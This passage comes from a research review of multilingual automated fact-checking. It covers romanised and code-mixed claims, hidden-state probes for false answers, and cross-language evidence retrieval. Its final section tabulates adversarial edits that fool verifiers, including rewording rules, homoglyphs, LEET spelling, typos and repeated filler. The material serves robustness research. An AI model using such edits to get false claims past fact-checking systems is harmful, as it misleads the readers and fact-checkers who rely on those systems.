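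The rewriting didn't always work. Another headline quotes the home minister, Amit Shah, as saying that the Congress party wants a separate law for the Gandhi family. In the passage rewritten to refute it, Shah still says that Congress has demanded such a law, and the only addition is that he agrees. The passage still supports the headline, so a verifier that read it correctly would be marked wrong.

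The table gives macro-F1 in %. The labels are nearly balanced, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Verifier | English | Hindi | Bengali | Mixed Hindi and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alignment, no language model | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 56.3 |
| mDistilBERT | 85.2 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| mBERT | 83.2 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| XLM-R | 86.9 | 73.0 | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| MuRIL | 77.3 | 73.7 | 82.0 | 36.7 |
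| IndicBERTv2 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 |

The best score on mixed claims is 8.7 points below the best in English but only 2.0 below the best in Hindi. Two of the five fine-tuned models, mDistilBERT and XLM-R, did better on mixed claims than on Hindi claims. XLM-R is the best model for mixed text according to the abstract, but mDistilBERT scores higher in the results. Their recall differs by three claims out of 162, which is too few to rank them.

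The claims and the amount of training data also differ between languages. The models were trained on 1,266 English pairs, most of them written entirely by GPT-3.5, and only 159 mixed pairs. The gap between English and mixed text may come from the training data as much as from the mixing.

A shortage of training examples, rather than Hinglish itself, could explain much of MuRIL's collapse. The model labelled 137 of the 162 mixed claims "refuted" and got only 70 right, fewer than the 81 expected from a coin toss. Pal and colleagues point to the romanised script, but Thakur and colleagues built their best verifier on MuRIL, using about seven times as many Hinglish claims to train it.

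The word alignment method ignores meaning. It uses an algorithm that biologists developed to find matching stretches of DNA, and labels a claim "supported" if enough of its words occur in the evidence in roughly the same order. It scored about 70% in English, Hindi and Bengali, so many of the labels can be guessed from shared words alone. On mixed claims it scored 56.3%, even though the researchers had tuned it separately for them. Irregular spelling is a likely reason, since the method matches only identical words.

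### Quiz questions in mixed languages

The remaining studies test other tasks, such as answering questions and sorting health messages. They show where models have difficulty with mixed-language or romanised text, but the size of a performance drop on these tasks doesn't predict the drop in claim verification.

CodeMixQA, a test by Winata and colleagues, covers the widest range of languages. They started with 1,000 English questions that have short factual answers and had GPT-5.2 rewrite each question in mixed language. The test combines English with 12 other languages, from Spanish to Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their own scripts and in Latin letters, making 16 variants in all.

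The models answered from memory. Averaged over 11 models, F1 fell from 16.9% on the English questions to 14.6% on the mixed ones. Winata and colleagues report a drop of about 11% relative to each model's English score. GPT-4.1's score fell 8%, from 40.1 to 36.8, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B's fell 26%, from 22.3 to 16.5. No version of the questions was entirely in Hindi or Spanish, so the drop combines the effect of mixing languages with the effect of moving away from English.

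Winata and colleagues also report that models performed better when the mixing was denser. They base this mainly on questions that kept English grammar but had many words replaced. Models averaged 14.9% on those and 14.4% on questions with the other language's grammar. The English grammar may have helped more than the dense mixing. In Hindi, for instance, the questions with English grammar were the least densely mixed, scoring 0.35 on the researchers' version of the index, compared with 0.54 for those with Hindi grammar.

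Native speakers rated the questions with English grammar the least natural, at 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.9 for those with the other language's grammar. Models therefore did slightly better on the kind of mixing that people are least likely to write. A test built from such sentences would overstate how well a verifier works.

Writing the questions in Latin letters had no consistent effect on scores. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4% on the Hindi and English questions in either script. GPT-OSS 120B scored 4.8 points lower on the Marathi questions when they were romanised and 4.3 points lower on the Bengali ones, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.6 points higher on the Bengali ones. A model romanised the questions, so the spellings were probably more regular than those people use.

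### The same health message in two scripts

Khullar and colleagues found a clearer loss with real messages. They used 3,153 WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and carers in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. A model had to label each one "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". The last label resembles a verifier's "not enough information", but it means that the message is vague rather than that evidence is missing.

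They scored eight models with weighted F1, which averages each label's F1 in proportion to how common the label is. The five strongest, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between one and eight points lower on average on romanised messages than on messages in native script. The largest loss for a single model and language was 24 points, in Nepali.

The people who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions or write more carelessly. To isolate the effect of script, the researchers took 453 English health prompts that doctors had sorted by urgency and had GPT-4o translate each one into the six other languages in both scripts. With the content held constant, romanised prompts scored 5.4 points lower on average across five models. This is better evidence of a script effect than the 24-point figure, which reflects several causes.

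Changing the script of a message within one language alters its form but not its meaning, much as a perturbation does. Anyone can do this by typing a rumour in Latin letters, without knowing anything about the verifier. Khullar and colleagues did not test rumours, but if the loss they found carried over, romanised claims would weaken a verifier even when nobody meant to attack it.

Most of the errors were messages wrongly labelled "insufficient information". Four of the strongest models made this error on 12.8% of the non-emergency messages in native script and 25.2% of the romanised ones. A typical example is a romanised Hindi question about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o recognised it as a general inquiry but still called it too vague to classify, although it had accepted a similar question in native-script Marathi. A verifier that made the same error would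 leave more romanised claims unchecked.

Qwen3-32B's labels were also less stable for romanised messages than for those in native script, in both datasets. The researchers ran the model on each message at several settings of temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, and checked how often the label changed.

### Restoring the original script

If Roman script is the problem, converting messages back to the language's native script should help. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for the romanised WhatsApp messages, then tested two models again. They also tried translating the messages into English. The table gives weighted F1 in %.

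| Messages given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Written in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanised | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, then translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, then converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Translation and script conversion both recovered most or all of the loss, and conversion did slightly better. One likely reason is that conversion keeps the original words, so it has fewer chances to change the meaning. A newsroom that already translates claims into English could test script conversion as an inexpensive alternative.

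Converting every message can make results worse, however. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to convert every romanised message and then reason about it step by step, it recognised only 51.7% of emergencies, down from 64.3%. They got better results by using this longer prompt only when the model's first answer was "insufficient information". That raised emergency recognition to 69.3% and weighted F1 from 75.9% to 82.5%, and only 24% of messages needed the second step. A fact-checker could likewise convert only the claims that the verifier leaves undecided.

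### Romanised Bangla needs fewer tokens but scores worse

Languages that need many tokens per word tend to get worse results. Writing them in Latin letters might help, since tokenisers handle those letters efficiently. In *5-DIALECTS-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,000 short texts in five regional dialects of Bangla, each in Bangla script and in Latin letters. They had removed heavily mixed texts, so the comparison is about script alone. Dialect also makes fact-checking harder, since a claim reworded in a dialect may no longer match an earlier fact-check.

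Romanised text needed about 0.4 tokens per character, while Bangla script needed 0.4 to 1.25, depending on the model. The saving per word is probably smaller, because Latin spelling writes out vowels that Bangla script leaves implicit. The romanised versions still generally scored worse, so long token sequences can't be the main cause of the lower scores.

The loss varied by task. The table compares results obtained without worked examples. BLEU measures how closely a translation into English matches a human one, and F1 measures how well a model separates opinions from factual statements.

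| Model | BLEU, Bangla script | BLEU, romanised | F1, Bangla script | F1, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 70.6 | 67.0 |

Performance dropped far more in translation than in classification. Fact verification also involves choosing a label, but it usually requires understanding the exact content of a claim, which telling opinion from fact often doesn't. Its losses could therefore fall anywhere between the two.

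Some of the paper's other figures need checking. When the models received worked examples, romanised text lowered precision, recall and F1 on the classification task by exactly 2.0 points for all seven models. After fine-tuning, it lowered BLEU by exactly 12.0 points for all four models tested. Independent measurements would almost never show the same drop for every model, so neither set of figures is strong evidence.

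Jawad and colleagues also tried converting the romanised text back to Bangla script, but this recovered almost none of the loss. On chrF++, a translation score based on short runs of letters and words, Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.1 with the original script, 57.8 with romanised text and 55.6 with the restored script. They conclude that romanising permanently destroys information.

This appears to contradict Khullar and colleagues, but the two teams restored the script in different ways. Jawad and colleagues used fixed rules that replace each Latin letter or group of letters with a Bangla one, and the restored text had character error rates of 14% to 21%. Several Bangla letters share one Latin spelling, so the words for "donation" and "right" (as opposed to left) both become "dan", although they begin with different letters in Bangla script. A fixed rule always produces the same letter, whereas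 GPT-4o can use the rest of the sentence to work out which word the writer meant.

The information can therefore often be recovered from context. The failed conversion mainly shows that simple rules are unsuited to the task. But dialects have no standard spelling, so they may also be harder to restore than the messages in *Script Gap*.

### Detecting false answers from hidden states

A model may misread a Hinglish text, or it may process the text well enough and still answer badly. Singh (2026) looked for signs of the second failure in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* Singh gave three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) passages and questions that the passages answered.

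Singh had 1,190 questions in English and 2,242 in Hindi, and made a Hinglish version of each Hindi question by replacing some of its content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English words from a dictionary. The Hindi words stayed in Devanagari, so the Hinglish questions test language mixing but not romanisation. They are also neater than the mixed sentences people write.

An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. The table gives the share of correct answers.

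| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three models gave far more false answers in Hinglish (Hindi with some words replaced by English ones) than in English, and about as many as in Hindi.

The very low scores are suspicious. Mistral got only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions right, although its input contained the answers. The instructions were in English, so it may have answered in English, and a correct English answer would share no words with a Hindi reference. The scoring may therefore have marked many correct answers as wrong.

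Singh then trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether an answer is false, and tested whether a probe trained on English or Hindi answers could also do this for Hinglish ones. Singh recorded the hidden states just before the model began its answer and at the end of it.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on Hinglish, before the answer | AUROC on Hinglish, after the answer |
|---|---|---|
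| English | 0.876 to 0.917 | 0.924 to 0.939 |
| Hindi | 0.939 to 0.953 | 0.963 to 0.991 |

Even the weakest result is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the hidden states carry some information about whether an answer counts as correct. The Hindi probes' scores may be inflated, because the probes were trained on the same questions that Singh later turned into Hinglish and could have learned which questions each model gets wrong. If some answers were in English, the probes could also have learned to recognise an answer's language instead of its truth. The top score, 0.991, is for Mistral, where the probe had fewer than 23 correct Hinglish answers to detect.

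The English probes are better evidence because their training answers were presumably nearly all in English, so they had no language difference to learn. Surprisingly, they did better on Hinglish than comparable probes did on English, where AUROC ranged from 0.755 to 0.894. False answers may be easier to spot in Hinglish, perhaps because more of them are far from correct.

If the signal is real, part of the failure occurs when the model turns its internal state into an answer. Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared whole languages. But even if a probe can detect a false answer, the model may not encode the right one. The hidden states might only reflect uncertainty.

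Khullar and colleagues also looked for the point of failure by having GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before choosing a label and judge whether Qwen3-32B had understood the romanised message. On the prompts with constant content, the model had understood the message but chosen the wrong label in 91.8% of its errors in Hindi. In Telugu and Kannada, it had misunderstood the message in about 69% of its errors. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but the difference between the languages is large.

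When GPT-5.1 judged that the model had understood both versions of a prompt, weighted F1 was still lower for the romanised version (70.9%) than for native script (74.8%), so better comprehension alone would not remove the whole loss. For Hinglish, where models seem to understand most of the text, worked examples or a second check on undecided claims may help more than translation. For romanised Telugu or Kannada, the verifier first needs a version of the claim it can understand.

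## Finding evidence and earlier fact-checks across languages

In most of the tests described so far, the verifier received either the right document or no document. A system in daily use has to search for documents that bear on the claim or for an earlier fact-check of the same claim. Both searches are harder when the claim is in one language and the useful page is in another.

### Searching by shared words and by meaning

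BM25, the standard formula for matching words, gives a document points for every word it shares with the claim. With the usual settings, each shared word adds:

rarity × 2.5 × n / (n + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × length))

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and length is the document's length divided by the average. In a document of average length, a word that occurs once adds its rarity to the score, a word that occurs twice adds 1.43 times its rarity, and a word never adds more than 2.5 times its rarity, however often it occurs. For the dengue claim, "dengue" would count for far more than "water", and a page couldn't reach the top just by repeating "dengue".

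BM25 needs no training, so it works in any language. But it treats "cures" and "heals" as unrelated, and a Wolof claim may share only names and numbers with an English page.

An embedding model can in principle match a claim with evidence or an earlier fact-check in another language. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system then ranks documents by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Whether this works for a Wolof claim depends on how much Wolof the model has learned.

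Researchers often score a ranking with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant results near the top:

DCG = sum of 1 / log₂(position + 1) over the relevant results

nDCG = DCG / DCG of a perfect ranking

If only one sentence is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that sentence is ranked first, 0.63 when second and 0.5 when third. The variant nDCG@3 counts only the top three sentences, so a relevant sentence in fourth place adds nothing to the score.

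### Bad evidence can be worse than none

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured how much the search for evidence affects accuracy on four English datasets. Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models by 14 to 22 points. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model (accuracy in %, gain in points).

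| Dataset | No evidence | Evidence found by BM25 | Gain from gold over retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (political and social claims, web pages) | 64.0 | 70.8 | +14 |
| SciFact (biomedical claims, research abstracts) | 47.0 | 47.3 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck (social media posts, research abstracts) | 53.9 | 34.5 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER (climate claims, Wikipedia) | 24.0 | 44.2 | +22 |

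On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence that nobody had tampered with lowered accuracy by 19 points, and by 24 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On average, BM25 placed only 6.5% of the relevant abstracts in its top five from a collection of 394,269, so the model mostly read irrelevant ones. Some of its errors may have been reasonable, since "not enough information" is a fair answer to an irrelevant abstract even when the dataset labels the claim "supported". A leading commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with none.

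Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which fits three of the datasets better than it fits ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, adding the 15 points from the gold-evidence comparison to the model's 34.5% with evidence gives about 50%, still below the 53.9% it scored without evidence. This estimate is rough because the gold-evidence comparison used a slightly different word-matching method. A simple classifier that saw only the claims' wording reached 60.2% on ClimateCheck, so the labels can partly be guessed from wording, and evidence may have led the model to rely less on cues that happened to work.

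Informal wording probably made the search harder. On ClimateCheck, the words that a claim shared with its gold evidence made up an average of 4.7% of the distinct words in the two combined, compared with 8.7% to 12.2% on the other datasets. The study didn't cover other languages, but a claim and a page in different languages would normally share even fewer words.

### Finding the evidence for African health claims

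Azime and colleagues tested retrieval in *AfrIFact* separately from verdicts. In one test, the system was given the right document and had to pick out the sentences that settle the claim. The table gives nDCG@3 for BM25 and three embedding models.

| Method | Health, English | Health, African average | Culture and news, English | Culture and news, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.781 | 0.381 | 0.751 | 0.542 |
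| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.782 | 0.343 | 0.747 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.785 | 0.370 | 0.759 | 0.508 |
| AfriE5-Large-instruct | 0.742 | 0.407 | 0.701 | 0.521 |

Larger models helped little. The bigger Qwen3 model has 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its average score across African languages on health claims was only 0.027 higher. AfriE5, an embedding model for African languages, did best on health claims. BM25 beat every embedding model on culture and news.

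BM25 loses half its score outside English, even though it isn't designed for English any more than for Igbo. Translation may explain much of the loss on health claims. The English claims probably reuse words from the English documents, but people translated the claims and documents separately, so a Hausa claim may use one word for "fever" and the Hausa document another. In the culture and news half, which involved no translation, the gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.21, and Shona scored 0.796, higher than English. Zulu, which is related to Shona and builds words in a similar way, scored only 0.382, so the choice of documents probably matters too.

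The languages in which evidence is hardest to find aren't always those in which verdicts are least accurate. On health claims, BM25 retrieval scored lowest in Yoruba (0.223). It scored 0.446 in Wolof, higher than in any other African language except Swahili, yet GPT-5.2's verdicts on the same claims were least accurate in Wolof.

In the other test, the models had to find whole documents. Each health document exists in 11 languages, so a claim has 11 correct results. When Azime and colleagues required the models to find all 11, rather than only the one in the claim's language, scores fell by roughly 50% to 70%.

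Much of that fall comes from the stricter scoring rule. A top ten of only correct documents has a DCG of 4.54, of which the first document contributes 1. A system that ranked the right document in the claim's own language first but found none of its translations would therefore score 1 under the lenient rule and 0.22 under the strict one, a fall of 78%. If it also ranked one or two translations directly below that document, the fall would be about 50% to 70%.

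A fact-checker rarely needs the same page in 11 languages, so the fall overstates the practical harm for a claim that has a page in its own language. The fall matters more when no such page exists and the system depends on a translation, which these models tend to rank too low. The test doesn't measure this case directly, because the collection always included a page in the claim's language.

Even the best model performed poorly when the researchers merged all languages and subjects into one collection. On health claims, AfriE5 had an nDCG@10 of 0.298 in English and an average of 0.222 in the African languages. The paper recommends the Qwen3 models for health documents, but the largest of them scored only 0.207 in English and an average of 0.114 in the African languages.

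### Matching a post to an earlier fact-check

The other kind of search looks for a fact-check that someone has already written. If it finds one, the verifier doesn't have to judge the claim, and a Spanish fact-check could be used to check a Portuguese post. An embedding model usually selects a shortlist of fact-checks, and a language model may then decide whether each one addresses the post.

Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested that decision with six open-weight models. They used 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims in 20 languages, and in half of the pairs the two texts were in different languages. Only 16% of the pairs match, so a model that rejected every pair would have a macro-F1 of about 46%. The table gives the six models' average macro-F1 with English instructions,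 followed by the change in points when the researchers translated the instructions into the post's language.

| Prompt | Same language | Change | Different languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 63.9 | −4.0 | 57.0 | −3.9 |
| With a task description | 69.1 | +2.0 | 62.6 | +0.3 |
| With a description and ten examples | 65.6 | +1.2 | 61.5 | +0.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 70.7 | −1.3 | 63.1 | −2.7 |

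Models scored about six points lower on average on pairs in different languages than on pairs in the same language. The two groups contain different pairs, so some of the gap may come from harder matches. Qwen3 14B with step-by-step reasoning had the best result, with 85.2% on same-language pairs and 78.2% on cross-language pairs.

Translating the instructions did the most harm when the prompt was short. It lowered Qwen3 14B's score by 9.2 points on same-language pairs, while Gemma 3 27B did better with translated instructions under all four prompts. These results help explain why earlier studies disagree about whether to translate the prompt, since the answer depends on the model and on how well the prompt explains the task.

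Embedding models often shortlist a correct fact-check without ranking it first. Across 1,239 posts, the better of two models, Multilingual E5, had a correct fact-check in its top 20 for 88.5% of posts but ranked one first for only 38.8%. Cosine similarity couldn't separate good matches from bad ones, because wrong top results often scored as high as right ones. When Qwen3 8B screened the shortlist, a correct fact-check came first for 63.1% of posts. Gemma 3 12B raised the figure only to 42.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B left it almost unchanged at 38.9%.

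Vykopal and colleagues also describe a "retrieval bias" towards popular subjects. COVID-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved claims, while politics fell from 22.4% to 8.7%, so a post about local politics may bring up a fact-check about vaccines. The researchers acknowledge that a collection full of COVID-19 fact-checks would produce a similar skew, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it the embedding model causes. Individual claims didn't dominate the results, as no genuine claim came first for more than six posts. The item that came first most often, for 12 posts, was a stray piece of web-page code.

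Some of these errors arise because a rumour changes language as it spreads. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, give an example in which an embedding model splits versions of one claim into three groups, separating "heart attack" from "heart poison" and the Serbo-Croatian version from the Spanish and English ones. They trained the model further on 28,000 pairs of similar claims from a multilingual collection. This corrected many such splits, and groups with several languages improved the most. Training pushed different claims apart more than it pulled similar ones together. The average distance between dissimilar claims rose from 0.42 to 0.52, while the average distance between similar claims fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Three language models had labelled most of the pairs, so the new model may have learned their mistakes.

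### Dialect, slang and changed names

People also reword rumours within English. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit English claims as social media users might, by adding slang and misspellings, replacing names, and rewriting claims in four varieties, including Nigerian Pidgin and Jamaican Patois. GPT-4o then discarded edits that no longer fitted the original fact-check. In a human review, every edit it had kept was valid, but it had also discarded nearly half of the valid ones.

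The researchers searched for matching fact-checks with BM25 and 11 embedding models, then reordered the top 50 results with a reranker, a slower model that compares the texts more closely. They scored the results by mean average precision. For a post with one matching fact-check, the score is 1 divided by the match's position, so a match in fourth place scores 0.25. The table shows how many points each edit changed the score in a collection of 59,951 fact-checking articles, first without the reranker and then with it.

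| Search method | Jamaican Patois | Heavy slang and misspelling | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −10.2 → −1.8 | −11.9 → −8.0 | −19.2 → −19.1 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −15.3 → −1.3 | −17.6 → −14.3 | −11.3 → −19.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −8.6 → −2.5 | −11.2 → −6.6 | −3.7 → −10.5 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −3.2 → +0.9 | −3.0 → −4.6 | −13.0 → −11.7 |

Reranking removed most of the loss caused by Patois but much less of that caused by slang. When names were replaced, reranking increased the loss for two of the models because it helped the original claims more than the edited ones. Some of that loss may be correct behaviour. One of the paper's examples changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", which a fact-checker could reasonably call a new claim.

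NV-Embed-v2, built from a 7-billion-parameter language model, handled dialect and slang best but is slow and expensive to run. Magomere and colleagues therefore tried to make the much smaller all-mpnet-base-v2 better at handling such language. The next table shows its mean average precision on claims in Nigerian Pidgin, this time in a collection of 14,231 short fact-checks and without a reranker.

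| Repair | Original claims | Pidgin claims | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of posts and fact-checks | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Training to give original and edited claims similar embeddings | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrites each claim in a standard form first | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at everything but left it almost as sensitive to Pidgin as before. The other two fixes nearly removed that sensitivity. Rewriting needs no training, so a newsroom could try it first, though it requires a language model call for every post.

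The researchers report gains of up to 17 points on claims like those in the training data, although the combined repairs in the table gain 22. On 721 new claims from fact-checking organisations, the best combination raised the score from 0.53 to 0.62. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.64 without any repairs.

Nigerian Pidgin and Jamaican Patois share many words with standard English. A rumour that spreads from English into Hausa keeps far fewer of its original words, so the losses between separate languages are probably larger than those in this study.

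### Chatbots with web search choose different sources

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't depend on one collection of documents. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether web search helps models check claims from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts. X shows a note once contributors with differing viewpoints have rated it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned posts and notes from 2025 into 15,992 self-contained claims about politics or finance in five languages, each labelled true or false. The researchers tested the models on the most recent 3,578 claims.

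The table gives macro-F1 in % on the political claims. The models without search were given only the claim and its date. GPT-5-nano, Gemini and Grok ran in reasoning mode in those tests.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B, no search | 71.8 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5-nano, no search | 55.5 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
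| GPT-5-nano, search | 81.2 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 67.5 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 82.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| Grok 4.3, no search | 67.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Grok 4.3, search | 86.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

Without search, all four models scored highest in Japanese, so English had no general advantage. For each of the three models that could search, searching raised scores in every language, and most in English. Grok gained 18.4 points in English and between 9.8 and 13.4 in the other languages. This may be because good evidence is easier to find in English. But the claims differ between languages, and Japanese gained the most on the finance claims, so the pattern may instead come from the particular claims.

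Search may also have made the test too easy. The models searched after the notes had appeared, so they could have found the notes themselves or published fact-checks. For example, GPT-5-nano's sources for Japanese politics include the Japan Fact-check Center's site. Quelle and Bovet removed fact-checking sites from their search results to prevent this.

Singh and colleagues then compared the websites each model cited with those in the notes. They also repeated the test after giving the models the notes' links as starting points.

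| Model | Overlap with the notes' websites, own search | Overlap, with the notes' links | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.62 | 0.94 | +1.97 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.13 | 0.56 | +1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.67 (not significant) |

The researchers argue that models verify claims better when they choose sources more as people do, but the evidence is modest. Large increases in overlap with the notes' sources brought gains of less than two points, and Gemini, which shared almost no websites with the notes, was still more accurate overall than GPT-5-nano when both searched on their own. The labels also come from the notes, so a model that reads the notes' sources is more likely to agree with those labels. Grok's overlap was high partly because it cited about 22 links per claim, compared with about one for GPT-5-nano.

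The models also used different sources for the same language. On Japanese politics, Grok often cited the newspapers *Sankei* and *Nikkei*, while Gemini relied on general Google results and Japanese Wikipedia. Two chatbots can therefore give a Japanese user different verdicts even if they handle Japanese equally well.

### When no evidence exists in the claim's language

Singh and colleagues required every answer to be true or false and left out claims that the evidence couldn't settle, so their scores can't show whether a model would report that it had found nothing. AfrIFact includes a "not enough information" label, but it means that a particular document doesn't settle the claim. This differs from finding no document at all, which a verifier should report to the user.

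If a fact-checker finds no evidence in the claim's language, it should search in other languages, since the models in *Where's Waldo?* could generally use a fact that only another language's Wikipedia contained. For the dengue claim in Wolof, a health authority's page in French or English is enough to return "refuted". The answer should name the page and translate the deciding sentence into Wolof, so that the reader can see the evidence for the verdict.

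Suppose a Wolof post says a town council in Senegal has closed a market. English pages probably wouldn't mention the closure even if it had happened, so finding nothing in them is no reason to answer "refuted". The verifier should return "not enough information", list the languages it searched and pass the claim to someone who reads Wolof.

It also has to detect when a search returns only irrelevant pages, or it may repeat the losses on ClimateCheck. A minimum similarity score won't do this reliably, because wrong matches often scored as high as right ones in tests by Vykopal and colleagues. A second model could check each page for relevance, as Qwen3 8B did with some success.

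Developers could test all of this with the health half of AfrIFact by removing every document in the claim's language from the collection. They could then count how often a verifier finds the English version, returns "not enough information", or guesses.

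## Attacks on verifiers in English

Attacks in English provide a baseline for judging whether another language makes verifiers easier to fool. A misspelling that fools a verifier in both English and Swahili doesn't reveal a new weakness, but if verifiers have learned to handle misspellings in English, a failure in Swahili means that an old weakness has returned.

### Simple rewrites fooled the systems of 2018

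Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, wrote 65 rules for rewriting the most common sentence patterns in FEVER. One rule turned "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". They applied the rules to 2,708 claims and tested six systems on the rewritten claims, including the top four entries in the 2018 FEVER competition.

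Accuracy fell by 11 to 29 percentage points. Athene's fell the most, from 68.0% to 38.8%. The system with the smallest drop started at only 50.5%, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

Of the 65 rules, 23 keep the claim's meaning and 42 negate it, which reverses the correct verdict. The rewritten claims therefore catch verifiers that overreact to new wording as well as those that overlook the word "not". The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each kind of rewrite. The first two rows are for verifiers that received gold evidence.

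| System | Reworded, same meaning | Negated | Negated and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention, gold evidence | 11.9 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| ESIM, gold evidence | 16.2 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Athene | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Papelo | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |

Most systems lost more on the negated claims. Athene was the exception because it answered "supported" to most of the new claims, whatever the evidence. Papelo mostly answered "not enough information". The losses of 12 and 16 points with gold evidence are the most useful figures for later comparisons because they come from rewording alone.

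### Seventeen small edits

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) count 38 attacks that target the claim and 13 that target the evidence. Most studies use FEVER, but they share no standard models, measures or limits on how much an edit may change. A loss of 10 points in one study may therefore not mean the same as in another.

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 17 kinds of edit to the same 9,999 FEVER claims, divided equally among the three labels, and left the evidence unchanged. They compared a BERT model fine-tuned on FEVER with three prompted verifiers: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

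The table gives the attack loss in points, calculated from the reported accuracies. Where there are two numbers, the researchers applied a lighter and a heavier version of the edit. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as "n" and "ñ". LEET replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, as in "M3xican".

| Edit | BERT, fine-tuned | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, six examples | Llama 3, no examples |
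|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before any edit* | *94.0%* | *72.7%* | *83.8%* | *57.4%* |
| "Do not" becomes "don't" | 12.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| "Don't" becomes "do not" | 12.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| Numbers written as words | 12.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 12.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Wrong verb form ("were" for "was") | 12.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| One word repeated | 12.9 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
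| Opening words repeated at the end | 15.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 15.3 |
| "And true is true" added three times | 13.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| One letter doubled | 18.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| One letter inserted | 18.6 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 15.2 |
| One letter deleted | 18.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Typing error | 19.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Spelling by sound | 25.0 / 30.0 | 6.3 / 7.8 | 4.8 / 5.8 | 14.8 / 17.8 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 22.1 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
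| Homoglyphs | 18.4 / 23.1 | 7.7 / 10.2 | 7.6 / 14.2 | 7.7 / 9.9 |
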